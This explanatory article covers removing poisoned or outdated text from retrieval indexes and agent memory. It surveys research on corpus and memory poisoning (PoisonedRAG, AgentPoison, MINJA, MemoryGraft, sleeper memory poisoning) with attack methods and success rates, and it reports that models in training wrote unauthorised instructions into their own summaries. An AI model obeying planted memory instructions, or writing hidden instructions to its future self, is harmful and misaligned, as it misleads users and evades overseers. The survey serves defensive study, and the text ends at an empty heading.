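# Removing poisoned and outdated content from agent memory, vector stores and retrieval indexes

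## How retrieval systems and agent memories store text

A large language model generates each reply from its weights, which are set during training, and its prompt, the text a program supplies for that reply. Many products also store text outside the model. For example, a staff assistant looks up passages in the company handbook, and a personal assistant reads notes from last month's conversations. Operators can change the information the system uses without retraining the model, but false, malicious or outdated text can keep influencing answers and actions as long as it remains in the store.

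Deleting the original is rarely enough to remove such a sentence, because the software that makes stored text searchable also copies it, and in newer systems a language model rewrites it as well.

### One PDF in a retrieval system

Suppose a company uploads its travel policy as a PDF, and one sentence in it allows hotel rooms up to 180 euros a night without approval. The company's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it fetches stored text and adds it to the model's prompt before answering a question. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* describes the usual steps.

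The service cuts the text into chunks, which are passages it stores and retrieves as single units. By default, OpenAI's chunks are 800 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and each chunk repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before it. A 4,000-token policy therefore becomes nine chunks, and the hotel sentence usually appears in two of them unless it is near the beginning or end of the policy.

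An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. The service files these lists in a vector index, the data structure that finds the stored embeddings nearest to a query. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a query with embedding q and a chunk with embedding d, it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

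The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Two texts can score as similar without sharing any words. For example, for the query "When did we go to the moon?", OpenAI gives a score of 65% to a sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969, and 28% to a sentence about eating a moon cake, which shares several words with the query.

Weeks later, an employee asks whether a 170-euro room needs a manager's signature. The system embeds the question and returns the closest chunks, at most ten by default, each with its score and source file. A program pastes those chunks and the question into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Much of the attraction is that replacing a chunk can change the next answer without changing the model's weights. Developers can also add keyword matching, or restrict a search to a range of dates if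 someone attached a date to the file when adding it.

From then on, the uploaded file and its searchable chunks can be deleted separately. The command in OpenAI's *Delete vector store file* removes a PDF from one searchable store but leaves the uploaded file in place, while the command in OpenAI's *Delete file* deletes the file and removes it from every store. Google's service for its Gemini models deletes the raw upload after 48 hours by default, but keeps the imported chunks and embeddings until someone deletes them or Google retires the embedding model. An administrator who finds no PDF there can't tell from its absence whether the assistant still quotes it.

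### One message in an agent's memory

An agent is a language model that a program runs over many steps, with tools such as web search or e-mail. Agent memory is text or records that the agent keeps outside its weights and rereads in later sessions. A model writes most of this memory, whereas the PDF above was stored in the company's own words.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, follow a message in which a user, Alice, tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. Memory software such as Mem0, an open-source package, handles it in a loop:

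1. The software embeds the message and looks up earlier memories that resemble it.
2. It puts those memories, the new message and a few recent messages into a prompt.
3. A language model writes new memories from that prompt, for example the fact "Alice's door code is 74200" or, in the evening, a summary of the day.
4. The software embeds and indexes each new memory.
5. In later sessions it retrieves these memories for new prompts, including the prompts from which the model writes further memories. A week on, the door code passes from the summary into an entry in Alice's profile.

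The fifth step makes clean-up difficult. Ameur and colleagues ran a loop of this kind on LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long two-person conversations, and a small model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages. The average memory had about 25 direct inputs and, through earlier summaries, traced back to 167 messages. The count includes everything in the prompt, whether or not the model used it, so it is an upper bound on influence, but nobody can tell from the finished memory which of the 167 messages mattered.

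The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) puts the loop into two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input x, reads the relevant part R of its memory M, and takes an action a based on x, R and its goals g. The update U then combines the old memory with x, a, external feedback o and any reward r to produce the next memory. Because memory affects the action and the action affects the next memory, a single bad entry can spoil many later ones that never quote it.

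How much the loop corrects itself depends on the design, and Mem0's has changed. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which a model extracted candidate facts from new messages, using a running summary and the ten previous messages as context. The model compared each candidate with the ten most similar memories and chose one of four operations: add the fact, update an old memory, delete a memory that the new fact contradicted, or do nothing. In April 2026, Mem0 removed updating and deleting from this automatic step. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store now keeps both cities, and the search step is meant to rank the current one higher. The company reports that its LoCoMo score rose from 71.4 to 91.6 with the new method, but a correction no longer removes the outdated memory unless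 the application calls the separate update or delete command.

The new version also saves what the agent says, with the same weight as what the user says, so content from a retrieval index can end up in agent memory. If the assistant reads the travel policy and tells Alice that rooms up to 180 euros need no approval, the memory software can save that as a fact about her bookings. Deleting the PDF and all its chunks would not remove the saved fact.

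### Saved context

Some stored text reaches the prompt without any search. One example is conversation history, because the program resends the earlier turns of a chat with each new one. Another is instruction files, which are plain documents of house rules, project notes or preferences that the software loads at the start of every session. In some set-ups the agent also edits such a file. Mem0, which presents its own service as the alternative, describes this as "a Markdown file the agent has to maintain itself" (Markdown is a simple text format). A wrong line in an instruction file reaches every session, even when the question is unrelated to it.

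When the conversation history fills the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can take in at once, programs compact it. *REMORY* (2026) describes a sawtooth pattern in coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in which the input grows, shrinks at compaction and grows again. One common method, which *MemGym* (2026) uses as a baseline, keeps the beginning and the most recent part of the conversation word for word and replaces the middle with a model-written summary.

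Codex CLI's prompt for that summary, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), requests a handoff note to another model with progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences, remaining steps and any data or references needed to continue. It does not require the model to record whether a constraint came from the user or from a web page the agent opened. The next model receives the note with an instruction to build on the work already done. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) warns that any error the summarising model makes stays in memory permanently. This is slightly overstated when the full transcript survives on disk, because someone can redo the summary from it, but the running agent works from the summary.

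### Where one sentence can end up

Ameur and colleagues separate source objects, which the system received, from derived objects, which it made from others. A derived copy, in this sense, is a summary, extracted fact, embedding, cached answer or skill (a saved procedure that an agent can run again) that the system produced from earlier stored content. Alice's one message has at least three derived copies in text: the fact, the daily summary and the profile entry. With the storage underneath them, the places to check look like this:

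| Place | Hotel sentence from the PDF | Door code from Alice's message |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The uploaded file, and the folder or e-mail it came from | The raw message in the chat log |
| Searchable text | Usually two overlapping chunks | Extracted fact, summary, profile entry |
| Embeddings | One for each chunk | One for each memory |
| Caches | Prompts and answers that a program keeps for reuse | The same |
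| Saved context | Chats that quote the policy, their compaction summaries, instruction files | The same, for chats that mention the code |
| Agent memory | Facts that the software took from the assistant's own answers | Later memories that the model wrote from the three above |
| Change records | Earlier versions of the file | Logs of edited and deleted memories |
| Storage leftovers | Free database pages, vectors under soft deletion | The same |
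| Replicas and backups | All of the above, as of the day of the copy | The same |

Several copies of a stored text are easy to miss. Researchers can recover much of the original text from its embedding, even though the embedding looks like a meaningless row of numbers. Soft deletion marks a record as deleted so that queries skip it, but leaves its data in storage. A product's documentation may not list every copy the product keeps. According to its documentation, Mem0 by default stores extracted memories instead of a verbatim transcript. Ameur and colleagues read the code of version 2.2.1 and found a second database that holds raw messages in plain text, and a delete command that writes the deleted memory's text into a history table. Self-hosted Mem0 also creates a parallel collection for the names of people and things.

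### Poisoned and outdated content

Poisoned content is text that someone planted in the store to change what the system later says or does. Outdated content was correct when written but no longer applies. If the company lowers its hotel limit to 150 euros and leaves the old PDF in the store, the 180-euro sentence is outdated. If an outsider gets a page into the collection that sends employees to a fraudulent booking agency, that page is poisoned. Intent decides borderline cases, so last year's policy counts as poisoned if someone puts it back into the store to mislead.

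Outdated and poisoned text need different repairs. An outdated sentence came from an honest source and normally has a newer version, and a company may want to keep the old one to answer questions about the past, such as what a spending limit was in March. A poisoned sentence casts doubt on everything else that arrived by the same route, and its author may have worded it so that searches find it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, while stale memory overrides fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired.

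Similarity search doesn't detect poisoned or outdated text because the formula above uses only the query and the passage, not the passage's date, author or accuracy. A false page about hotel bookings will score like any other page on that topic.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) illustrates the problem of outdated text with a service that moved from port 8000 to port 8080. The sentences giving the old and new ports differ by one number, so their embeddings nearly coincide, and a question about the port matches both. In a small labelled set, 22 contradictions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.812 to the original fact, and 32 restatements had 0.800. With so few pairs, the gap is too small to show that contradictions are generally closer to the original, but the results do show that a similarity threshold would help little. The best threshold picked out restatements with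 a precision of 0.667, so a third of the items it selected were not restatements.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested this on real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the store held every version of a fact, similarity search ranked an outdated one first for 53% of 468 questions. All the questions concerned facts that had changed, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often search fails on ordinary questions. But when old and new versions are stored together, similarity search ranks them about as well as a coin toss would. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives a worked example of the same problem, in which a cancer patient's former and current treatments both match the doctor's question with a score of 0.8.

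### Five operations

People use "removing" for at least five different jobs, and a system can do one of them well while failing at the next.

To find poisoned or outdated content, an investigator has to identify the bad item and everything that came from it. This depends on provenance, the record of which inputs a stored item was made from. If the software kept no such record, the investigator has to work backwards from wrong answers or search for suspicious text.

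Withdrawing, or revoking, an item means declaring it no longer valid, whether or not anyone deletes it. Yadav's system, MemStrata, withdraws a fact when a new value arrives. It ends the old fact's period of validity, links it to its successor and leaves it out of ordinary searches. The old port number stays available for questions about the past. Withdrawal works only if every part of the system treats the marked item as no longer valid.

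Deletion removes the data itself, so soft deletion, despite its name, is closer to withdrawal. Ding and colleagues argue that deletion should also extend to summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and other derived records. They observe that forgetting in current designs usually changes one representation and leaves the others in place.

Rolling back returns a store to an earlier saved state. It can undo damage even when nobody knows its full extent, but it also removes every good memory written since. Replay is more selective, because the system runs its past memory-writing steps again without the bad input. Ding and colleagues use "rollback" more widely, to include undoing decisions and outside effects. Restoring the database does not undo these, so a payment that the agent has already made would have to be reversed separately.

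Searching each place in the table is a more thorough check that the removal worked than repeating the question that used to produce the wrong answer, which tests only one path. OpenAI warns that search results may still include content from a removed file for a short period, so a test run straight after deletion can fail even though the deletion is going through normally.

Research has covered these jobs unevenly. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored content, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rollback in any form. The jobs can also conflict. A company can roll back a poisoned upload by restoring an earlier backup, but this also brings back any text in the backup that the company has since deleted, unless someone deletes it again.

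## 2020 to 2024: replaceable indexes and the first poisoned collections

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) first described RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and counted an editable store among its main advantages. They paired a language model with a vector index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and called this memory "human-writable" because editing the text was enough to update it.

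### Swapping the index

To test the idea, they built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and compared it with their main one, from December 2018. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between the two dates and asked the system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The model's weights stayed the same.

The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. Swapping the indexes reduced accuracy to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

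The index mattered far more than the weights here, but the test was easy because it replaced all of Wikipedia at once, so every page about an office could change together. Lewis and colleagues didn't test the harder case of correcting one sentence while other pages still list the old president. The system also answered some questions from its weights alone. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it was right 11.8% of the time when none of the passages it had fetched contained the answer. A fact deleted from the index may therefore still appear in a reply.

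The paper warned that Wikipedia, or any other source, would probably never be entirely factual. By 2023 researchers were measuring how little content an outsider would have to add to a collection to poison it.

### What a planted text has to do

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used an optimisation program to write passages that search models would rank highly for almost any query. Adding up to 500 of them, less than 0.02% of the collection, was enough to reach the top results for more than half of the queries, even with the most resistant search models. But the passages were gibberish, and in a later test on Natural Questions they produced the attacker's chosen answer for only 1% of the questions, although they filled 99% of the places in the search results.

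Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, who ran that later test, worked out what was missing. Their attacker picks a question q and a false answer r, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. A planted text p then has to meet two conditions:

1. Retrieval: p is among the k texts that search returns for q.
2. Generation: a model that reads p gives r as its answer to q.

A poisoned text must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer, and these goals can conflict. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies of the question, search always returned them because they matched it exactly, but the attack worked only 3% of the time on Natural Questions. So they built each text from two parts. A language model writes a short false passage, and the attacker checks that a model reading only this passage gives the chosen answer. The attacker then puts wording that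 matches the question in front of the passage, which in the simplest version is the question itself. The attacker doesn't need to see the collection or query either the search model or the answering model, but does need a way to add text to the collection.

Researchers tested the attack on three public collections: Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5,233,329 texts from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823 texts from the web). For each collection, they chose 100 factual questions, had GPT-4 generate a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The model received the five best matches. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the attack success rate, meaning the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted, was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. It was at least 88% with each of seven other models of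 the time. Without planted texts, the PaLM 2 system had answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly, in the same order.

These success rates are slightly too high for most of the models, because a trial counted as a success if the attacker's chosen answer appeared anywhere in the reply. One reply counted even though it said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours. When the researchers read the Natural Questions replies, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%. They also planted texts among 21 million chunks of the December 2018 Wikipedia and succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Lewis and colleagues had used the same month's edition to show how easily an index could be updated.

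Search returned a planted text for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not chosen, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checks the system with general test questions would probably not notice the attack.

### Five texts among millions

Five texts are enough because the model receives only what search returns. Suppose an outsider wants a company's assistant to send staff to a fraudulent booking agency. The collection holds 2,681,468 legitimate texts, and search returns the five closest to each question. An employee asks which agency to use for hotels. Say the closest legitimate passage, which names the real agency, has a similarity score of 0.74. The outsider's five texts repeat the question almost word for word and score between 0.80 and 0.86, so the legitimate passage drops to sixth and never reaches the model.

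The planted texts make up about two millionths of the collection but all of the evidence in the prompt. Adding ten million more pages about payroll or parking would make no difference, because none of them would come near 0.80 for this question. Adding accurate pages about hotel bookings might help. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that the same attack succeeded 62% to 81% of the time on the three original collections, and 3% to 8% of the time after they added many more texts with the correct answers.

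Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five texts in the prompt were planted. The attack succeeded this often:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The top row is discouraging for clean-up. If an administrator finds and deletes four of the five planted texts, one remains among four genuine texts, and in this test a single planted text still produced the false answer about half the time.

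### How planted text gets in

These experiments started with the false text already in the collection. In practice, false text arrives by the same routes as legitimate text, including the public web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets for training models. Some of these datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domain names on them have expired. For $60, someone could have bought enough of these names to control 0.01% of either of two large image collections. A retrieval index built from web pages has the same weakness.

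False text is harder to keep on Wikipedia, since editors undo vandalism within minutes on average. But the official snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. The false text then stays in the snapshot even after editors correct the live article. An index built from that snapshot would keep the false text until the operator imports a newer snapshot.

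Anyone who can save a file to a shared drive or wiki can add content to an index built from it. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers questions from a company's own documents. In the test, a saleswoman at a fictional company saved a false sales report alongside her manager's true one. Copilot presented both reports with links, so a reader would have seen the conflict. The false report displaced the true one only when it also included an instruction to prefer it. Another version stopped Copilot from citing its sources, which removes the easiest clue for later investigators. *ConfusedPilot* also found that a document could keep altering answers after it was deleted.

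People outside the company can add text to the collection through uploaded files and support tickets. SecureLayer7, a security-testing firm, lists ticket text, help-desk attachments and customer PDFs among the routes it sees most often. Someone who reads a file before accepting it can still miss hidden text. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites an attack that hid text in standard document formats and succeeded 74.4% of the time across five RAG frameworks.

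Patil's defence checks each document's signature on entry and compares its content with trusted sources. In a small test, it stopped every new attack document. But 17.5% of attacks succeeded when an insider altered documents already in the collection, a change that a system can miss if it inspects text only on arrival.

### Planted experience

Some agents store records of past tasks, each with a request and the steps that solved it, and look up similar records as examples for a new task. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) extended poisoning to these stores. The attacker plants records whose requests each contain a short trigger phrase. An optimisation program looks for a phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the nearest records are all planted. For requests without the phrase, the agent still retrieves legitimate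 records and behaves almost normally.

They attacked three agents:

| Agent | Stored items | Planted | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 experiences | 20 | A sudden stop |
| Question answering | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | A wrong or unhelpful answer |
| Health records | 700 experiences | 2 | Deletion of patient data |

The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, with less than 0.1% of the store planted. The 80% figure fits only retrieval. The agent fetched only planted items in 81.2% of trials, and the intended effect followed in 62.6% of trials. The 0.1% figure is too low for the health-records agent, where two of about 700 records were planted, or nearly 0.3%.

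Even the 62.6% is probably too high, because the question-answering agent's score seems to include ordinary mistakes. With Meta's Llama 3 as the model, this agent got about half of its questions wrong without any attack. A rival method still scored 45%, although its planted items took over the search in only 1.2% of trials. The driving and health-records results are better evidence.

The attack also works only if the attacker can write to the agent's store and the trigger phrase appears in a later request. The researchers gave their attacker a copy of the embedding model as well, although phrases tuned on one model often worked on others. Later attacks planted entries through ordinary conversation, so they did not need direct write access.

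Such records can be hard to clean up. For the driving agent, Chen and colleagues took genuine records of situations in which stopping was the right decision and added only the trigger phrase. An inspector who checked whether each record described a sensible action would have passed all of them.

### Defences when the system answers

Most early defences tried to protect the answer without changing the store. Zou and colleagues tested one that rewords the question before searching, so that planted texts match it less closely. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Chen and colleagues had mixed results with the same idea. Without the defence, the attack succeeded in 54% to 69% of trials. With it, the rate was 50% on the driving agent, 62% on the question-answering agent and 17% on the health-records agent.

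Retrieving more texts also gave only limited protection. With 45 clean texts and five planted ones in the prompt, the attack on HotpotQA still worked 41% of the time. The longer prompts took more computation to process.

Two other defences look for suspicious text in the collection itself. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a passage, which is high for gibberish. But GPT-4 wrote the false passages in *PoisonedRAG*, and they read like normal prose, so a threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of legitimate texts. The other defence deletes exact duplicates, which had no effect on the attack's success rate because the five false texts for each question were all worded differently.

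A more promising defence, RobustRAG (2024), has the model answer from each fetched passage separately and then combines the answers, so one bad passage can't influence how the model reads the others. Chen and colleagues object that this can't help when all the fetched passages are planted, which is the usual outcome of Zou's attack with five texts. In Patil's simulation, RobustRAG let through at most 0.5% of attacks, but the same attacks succeeded only 8% to 13% of the time with no defence.

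Even a filter that works perfectly at answer time leaves the planted text in the store, where another program may read it without the filter. Zou and colleagues considered having someone inspect the retrieved texts after a wrong answer, but thought this too slow to be practical because wrong answers have many other causes. In 2025, when tests showed that newer filters also gave only partial protection, other researchers began to automate that inspection.

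## 2024 to 2026: how false entries get into agent memory

*PoisonedRAG* and *AgentPoison* assume an attacker who can put text into the store. Once agents began to write their own memory, an attacker only had to get the agent to read some text. The attacker can be another user or the owner of a web page that someone asks the agent to summarise. The effect may come weeks later, in a new conversation that does not involve the attacker.

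Such an attack still has to get through three steps. As Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, set out, the system must save the false entry, retrieve it in a later session and then act on it:

P(attack works) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Published success rates often measure just one of these factors, so a rate near 100% may mean only that the agent usually saved the entry.

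### Training an agent with ordinary requests

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, planted entries simply by using the agent. Like the driving agent in *AgentPoison*, the agents they attacked look up records of past tasks as examples, and all users share one memory. In one test, the attacker wanted any request about a certain patient to return another patient's data. The attack, MINJA, goes like this:

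1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a false reason for looking up the second patient instead.
2. The agent accepts the reason, repeats it as the first step of its own reasoning, and saves the request and the reasoning as a record.
3. The attacker sends similar questions with less and less of the false reason. The agent retrieves its own earlier records and copies the step from them.
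4. In the end the agent switches patients with no prompting at all. The newest records pair a normal question with false reasoning, so they closely match what a doctor would later ask.

A reviewer who read only the requests in those last records would find nothing wrong, because the false step is in the part the agent wrote.

The researchers attacked a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's own requests and for 76.8% of later requests that mentioned the victim. The second figure, the one that matters to a victim, ranged from 57% when the attack swapped patients to 99% when it swapped products.

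These memories were tiny, starting with at most four records, and each test mixed 10 to 15 attack requests with 30 to 50 ordinary ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping one patient for another fell from 69% to 31%, although it stayed above 80% in the two other settings they tried. MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory. If each user has a separate one, the attacker has to get into the victim's account first.

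### Planted successes

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, exploited the same habit of copying past work, but planted the records through a file. They targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source MetaGPT project. The agent saves successful tasks and imitates them. The attacker puts documentation into a project that the agent will work on. When the agent reads the file and runs its code, the code builds a memory store with 100 sound records and ten that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. The unsafe records carry reassuring labels such as "safe".

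Over 12 ordinary data tasks, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) came from the ten planted records. The agent searched by keyword and by embedding and kept the results of both searches, so a planted record needed to rank highly in only one.

The experiment measured only retrieval. Srivastava and He write that the agent then adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they do not report in how many tasks. The set-up also favours the attacker, because the agent runs any code it finds in a document, which is a more serious weakness than its memory. The result supports only the narrower claim that a few records written to resemble common requests can make up a large part of what an agent retrieves.

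### A false memory from a shared document

Sleeper memory poisoning, an attack described by Pulipaka and colleagues, needs neither a shared memory nor an agent that runs code from documents. The attacker controls one document and has no access to the memory or to any later conversation. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise a hotel guide. A hidden instruction in the guide leads the assistant to save the false claim that she always books through a certain agency. When she asks it to find her a room a month later, it may use that agency because of the saved claim.

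To find an instruction that worked across many documents, the researchers had one language model propose wordings and another criticise the failures. They then tried it on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, with six models from the first half of 2026. In some runs the model saved memories itself, and in others separate memory software such as Mem0 watched the conversation and decided what to keep. The false memory got into the store this often:

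| Model | Preference or belief, saved by the model | Preference or belief, saved by separate software | Instruction for an action, saved by the model | Instruction for an action, saved by separate software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
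| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

How many false memories an agent saves depends on its prompts and memory tools as well as its model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when the researchers gave it prompts and tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

The system retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of later requests on the same topic and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once retrieved for a related request, the memory affected 42% to 85% of conversations and 60% to 89% of agent tasks. The paper's abstract highlights the 60% to 89% range, which excludes cases where the system never saved or never retrieved the memory. When saving, retrieval and effect on the output are all counted, the attack worked in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. It worked for at most 5% of unrelated requests.

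The researchers also tried the attack by hand on public websites. It planted the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these results show that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how often a new attempt would work.

### Four write channels and six kinds of attack

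By mid-2026 there were enough separate attacks to sort. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, started from the four occasions on which an agent writes to its long-term memory:

1. **Explicit instruction.** A text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given.
2. **Standing policy.** The system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) tells the model to save whatever seems useful, and the model judges what qualifies.
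3. **Compaction.** The agent saves the model's summary of a long or finished conversation.
4. **Experience turned into procedure.** The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a skill for next time.

In the last three, a model decides what to keep, so an attacker can succeed without giving any order to save. Dash and colleagues describe six classes of attack on these channels and tried them on two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with 3,240 test cases. What they call the attack success rate counts only whether the agent saved the false entry. They report separately how often a saved entry affected a later session, and multiplying the two rates gives the "saved and used" columns here:

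| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and used | Hermes: saved | Hermes: saved and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside text says to remember something | 1 | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| The text says to save it once the user gives some common reply, such as "yes" | 1 | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| The text repeats a claim so that the summary keeps it | 3 | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
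| A false fact looks worth saving | 2 | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| An invented record describes a past success | 2 | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| A task includes a harmful step, which ends up in a skill | 4 | no such channel | no such channel | 58.3% | 36.0% |

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap between them comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, which makes it better at remembering but also easier to poison. In OpenClaw, a memory reaches the model only if the model calls a search tool.

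A saved skill may get worse with use. Hermes revises its skills after running them and treats any step that caused no error as working, so later revisions can build on a harmful step.

The researchers tested only one model, so the percentages may not apply to other agents. In the e-mail, Slack and web tasks, they also gave the agents attack text already labelled as untrusted data, which may have made the agents more careful than usual.

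Compaction can also go wrong without an attacker. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that models in training had written unauthorised instructions into their own context summaries.

### Three levels of difficulty

Dash and colleagues grouped attacks by how false entries get into memory, while *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) groups them by how hard it is to recognize an entry as harmful when it arrives.

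At the first level, a single record is openly harmful. For example, a note might give an attacker's address as the new location of the company's software.

Records at the second level are harmful only together. For example, an attacker mentions in one conversation that the company has two places to run its software, says in another that the new one is faster, and gives its address in a third. An agent that later retrieves all three may conclude that it should use the attacker's address.

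At the third level, a record lies dormant until a natural trigger occurs. For example, an instruction to send a copy of the monthly financial report to an outside address has no effect until someone asks for that report.

Gao and colleagues built 1,227 test cases and ran them on ten models with three kinds of memory. Without planted records, the agents did the tasks correctly 94% of the time. With planted records and no defence, they did what the attacker wanted 63% of the time. That rate was 45% at the first level, 52% at the second and 77% at the third. Attacks that arrived in tool results or in messages from other agents worked better than those typed in by a user. The second-level rate would probably have been higher if search had returned every fragment more often, because the attack usually fails when one is missing.

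The researchers then removed the planted records from the search results and repeated the tasks. Where the agent had followed the attacker, its answer became correct again in 96% of cases at the first level, 89% at the second and 92% at the third. This is encouraging for clean-up, but a major limitation is that the researchers already knew which records to remove.

They also measured how far two fragments depend on each other. Let Δᵢ be the change in the answer when record i is missing, and Δᵢⱼ the change when i and j are both missing. The interaction is

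Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

If a change of 1 means that the attack fails completely, an attack that needs both fragments has Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, because removing either one stops it. If either fragment is enough, removing one changes nothing, and Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Level-two cases averaged 0.176, so the attacks tended to depend on both fragments, and deleting one would often help. The planted texts in *PoisonedRAG* were closer to the second case, since a single one was often enough.

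### How one entry becomes several

Most of these tests end after one later task, but in practice an agent keeps working and writing to its memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this longer use in *MemoryDojo*. They built 155 chains of tasks, added an attacker's text to one tool result in the first session, and let the agent continue with office, travel, banking and chat tasks. They did this with five open-source memory systems, tuning the attacker's text to each, and ran the agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

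| Memory system | Runs with at least one later attack | Poisoned retrievals that included a later copy | Runs with at least one later attack, after a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 71.0% | 62.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 30.1% | 37.3% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 50.5% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 39.8% | 46.1% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 66.7% | 52.3% | 45.2% |

When an agent retrieves a false entry and acts on it, it saves a record of what it did, which may include a copy of the attacker's instruction. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least one such copy. An administrator who deleted only the entries from the first session would have left those sessions exposed.

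The systems differed because each rewrites and searches its memory differently. Graphiti usually stored the attacker's text but returned it in only about a third of later sessions, because its search returns short facts about how things are related, not the full saved text. Before the researchers tuned the attacker's text, Mem0's fact extraction omitted it in 39% of runs.

For the last column, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations per run. The attacker's text then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. Part of the drop came from mixing tasks from all four areas in these chains, which weakened the attack even without the history. But in mixed chains, adding the history cut the share of later tasks affected in Letta from about 15% to none. Together with the MINJA result for swapped patients, this suggests that tests on nearly empty memories overstate the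 risk to someone who has used an assistant for months. The risk is still not small, as Memora's 45% shows.

### Attempts by real companies

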